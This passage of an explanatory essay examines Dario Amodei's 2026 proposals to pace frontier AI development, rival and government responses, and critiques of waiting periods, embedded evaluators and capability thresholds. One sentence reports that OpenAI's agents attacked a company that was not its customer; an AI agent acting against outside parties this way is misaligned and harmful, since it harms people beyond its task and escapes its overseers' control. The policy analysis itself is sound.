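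1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law may forbid some of these agreements, so the companies would need help from governments.
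3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The agreements with China would start small, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, perhaps with a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons and a requirement for tests before release. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement might follow later. Meanwhile, Amodei wants the United States to widen its lead over the next three to five years, partly by tightening its chip controls, because he thinks a bigger lead would leave more room to negotiate.

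### How rivals and governments answered

Altman had moved in the same direction almost as quickly. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that he said on a podcast on 28 July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. When OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter, it said the need would come "at some point in the future". In September, within a day of Amodei's essay, Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Reece (2026) reproduced the reply in a blog post, *Pacing the frontier*, and remarked that the two men don't agree on very much.

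Hassabis had already called for an international standards body to set protocols for new models, which Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive endorsed. He also supported Amodei's essay. But common protocols don't by themselves slow anyone down, and Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

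Musk posted "Dario is right" but then heavily qualified his agreement. According to Outlook India, he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger that worried Amodei most, because AI speeds up AI research inside the labs, on models the public may never see.

Meta was the least willing company and declined to comment on the employees' letter. Aditya Sinha, a policy specialist, writes in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company telephoned the president in August to stop a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading labs. If Sinha is right, Zuckerberg was consistent, while Musk went from blocking a common regulator to applauding a common slowdown in about a month. Sinha also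 points out that none of the executives who endorsed the essay specified a rate, so their endorsements did not commit them to one.

President Trump refused. Within three days of the essay, he called fear of AI a "hoax", and he said in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins." The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, described the plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, reported both reactions and concluded that the slowdown would not happen.

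Trump's position is a simple version of the race argument, in which only who finishes first matters. The Chinese newspaper was polemical, but Amodei had given it something to criticize by proposing both to negotiate with China and to hold it back. The two governments still have not ruled out talking. Later in September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauded it. A hotline can help both sides after an accident, but it doesn't require either to slow down.

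### Five principles, and no pause

In his November sequel, Amodei turned the call into an outline for American legislation, with five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest summary. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- They would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, not only when they released it, and would report serious incidents.
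- A government agency or licensed third party would test and audit the models. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company, not just Anthropic and OpenAI, would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
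- Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had kept up. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed every rule.

The waiting period would be the most restrictive measure. Anthropic is itself trying only a 14-day version. Between July and October it finished a new model about every six weeks, so a 60-day wait after each would keep its capabilities researchers one or two models behind the newest. But the rule would cover only models much more capable than their predecessors, so its effect would depend a good deal on who decides what counts as "much more capable."

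None of this is a pause. In the sequel, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons.

*Authoritarian states must not build AI first.* This is a good reason for America not to stop alone, as Amodei's own figures show. He says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and a country that slows down alone can gain no more time than its lead. If American labs with a twelve-month lead went at half speed while Chinese labs kept going at full speed, the Chinese would catch up in two years, and the Americans would have gained one year. With a six-month lead, they would gain six months. So the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants is at or beyond the limit of what America could gain by itself, unless it could also slow China.

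But Mowshowitz replied on 2 December that Amodei's fear of losing to China is no reason to refuse a pause that China joins. He also thinks that China, if it did catch up, would be less likely than Amodei fears to push the frontier much further. It is harder to say whether China would agree to anything on these terms. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that America should threaten to hold back China's AI to get a mutual deal. If this is right, widening America's lead helps only if America is willing to give up some of it in the deal.

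Sinha is more sceptical of export controls on chips. He cites a race model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader would pause but the country behind sprints to catch up. As he reports it, the sprint ends when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, not when its supply of chips falls. On that view, sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing would do more to end the sprint than export controls would. Controls may still be useful for gaining time.

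The great benefits of AI are a reason to build it eventually and not to wait very long, but even for people hoping for a cure, they don't rule out a pause of about the length Amodei says would help. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he has reason to worry about delay. In Bostrom's timing model for people alive now, the best wait is 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, and about a year and a half if it starts at 10 per cent. Both starting risks fall within the range Amodei gave in 2023, and halving the risk each year is one way to read his claim that a year or two could greatly reduce it.

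*It is possible to build AI safely.* Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Even if safe AI is possible, it doesn't follow that anyone knows how to build it. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the employees' letter wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Someone could accept this, still believe that safe AI is possible, and conclude that labs should pause until they have better tests.

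Amodei thinks a global pause is unlikely because governments would struggle to check that everyone had complied, but the speed limit he hopes to agree with China is no easier to check. His precedent is the arms talks of the 1970s, in which the superpowers limited missiles that satellites could count. Sinha observes that a data centre training a successor model looks exactly the same from outside as one answering users' questions. An inspector might even find it easier to confirm that a company had switched off its computers than that it was training slowly. Amodei's case for a speed limit is stronger within the United States, where regulators and embedded evaluators could see what the companies were doing.

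### Whom does a slower pace suit?

Some critics think that the whole proposal serves Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere but notes that his company was winning the race and about to go public when he called for a slowdown. Karpf expects the companies to revise any promise that gets in their way. Sinha describes how rules might protect the leading companies, since requiring a certificate for every model above some level of capability would freeze the companies' ranking on the day the rule began.

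The suspicion that these leaders want rules that favor their own companies fits some proposals better than others. Large companies can afford tests and audits more easily than small ones, although Amodei would exempt companies that are not near the frontier. A waiting period would probably hurt the lab with the best model most, because that lab has the most to gain from using it in research. Sinha notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and a regulator that is punishing a company usually hasn't been captured by it. A proposal also isn't bad just because it benefits the company making it. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, only a team with a lead can take much care without giving up the race, so one would expect the leader to be the first to ask for a slower pace.

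Karpf's objection about enforcement is stronger. Amodei compared his evaluators to bank supervisors, but those supervisors are inside banks because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also expects that evaluators, who earn a fraction of what the AI companies' employees do, will eventually apply for jobs at those companies. In November Amodei asked for a law requiring evaluators at every frontier company, which answers the objection that they lack legal force. It would answer the objection about independence only if the regulator employed the evaluators, as bank regulators employ their examiners.

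David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects, in Sinha's account, that the two leading labs can slow down without anyone's permission and that the threat of lawsuits already makes misaligned models costly for them. Anthropic did delay its next model on its own. But OpenAI's agents attacked a company that wasn't its customer. Lawsuits come only after the damage, and nobody could sue after the kind of catastrophe that the extinction statement describes.

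### When would a lab stop?

Engineers who run a dangerous plant usually have to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the plant is safe enough to operate. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to make a much better safety case for building superintelligence. Pacing can't replace one, because it only changes when a lab reaches a dangerous capability. It lowers the risk only if the lab uses the time well and would hold the model back if its safety work failed. Amodei's fifth principle depends on capability thresholds, but he proposed no values for them.

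Nate Soares made a similar complaint about the employees' letter, according to Mowshowitz. In Soares's view, experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90 per cent. He wrote that a bridge would close immediately if engineers disagreed like that about its safety. But closing a bridge only forces people to take a detour, whereas AI might save some of their lives. Accepting a 2 per cent risk therefore isn't quite as absurd for AI as it would be for a bridge, though this difference hardly matters if the risk is above 90 per cent.

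Amodei would reply that a qualified agency should set the thresholds, since fixed lists have gone wrong before. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they want the government to start preparing thresholds and ways of verifying compliance now. If a lab crossed a threshold, they would have it move people and computers from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. These doubts are a sensible reason to keep numbers out of a statute, but they don't explain why a company that promises to stop can't say what evidence would make it do so.

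Scott Alexander has asked whether lab leaders would accept a pause that bound every relevant party, and Mowshowitz was still asking Amodei in December. Amodei's writings are mixed on this. In September he listed a full pause as the most ambitious of several possible agreements with China, which suggests that his main objection was the difficulty of enforcing it. In November he also called a pause undesirable, but his fear of authoritarian states doesn't apply if they pause too. His remaining reasons are AI's benefits and his belief that safe AI is possible, and neither is a strong reason to refuse a pause of a year or two that everyone observes.

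### What Amodei has conceded

Anthropic was founded on the argument that a careful company could reduce the danger by doing good research and setting an example. Amodei still believes in the race to the top, but he now says self-regulation isn't enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everybody. He describes the measures Anthropic has taken on its own as experiments, not permanent commitments. How much Anthropic's caution protects anyone therefore depends on companies and governments it doesn't control.

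Asking for a slower pace also changes the premise that AI is coming anyway, on which Altman and Anthropic both relied. The plan works only if rivals can agree to slow down, including some who distrust each other. If they can, the founders may have given up on agreement too early, as Grace argued in 2022. If they can't, the labs won't get the extra time that Amodei thinks safety now requires, apart from the few months that the leading lab can give up without losing its lead. Amodei could reply that rivals will agree to slow down long before they agree to stop. That may well be true, but the labs have only begun to test it.

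The call for a slower pace has had little visible effect so far. Anthropic released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month that Amodei published his principles. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, as the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes, and Amodei has timed his outline well for them. But any law will need Trump's signature unless enough Republicans join them to override a veto.
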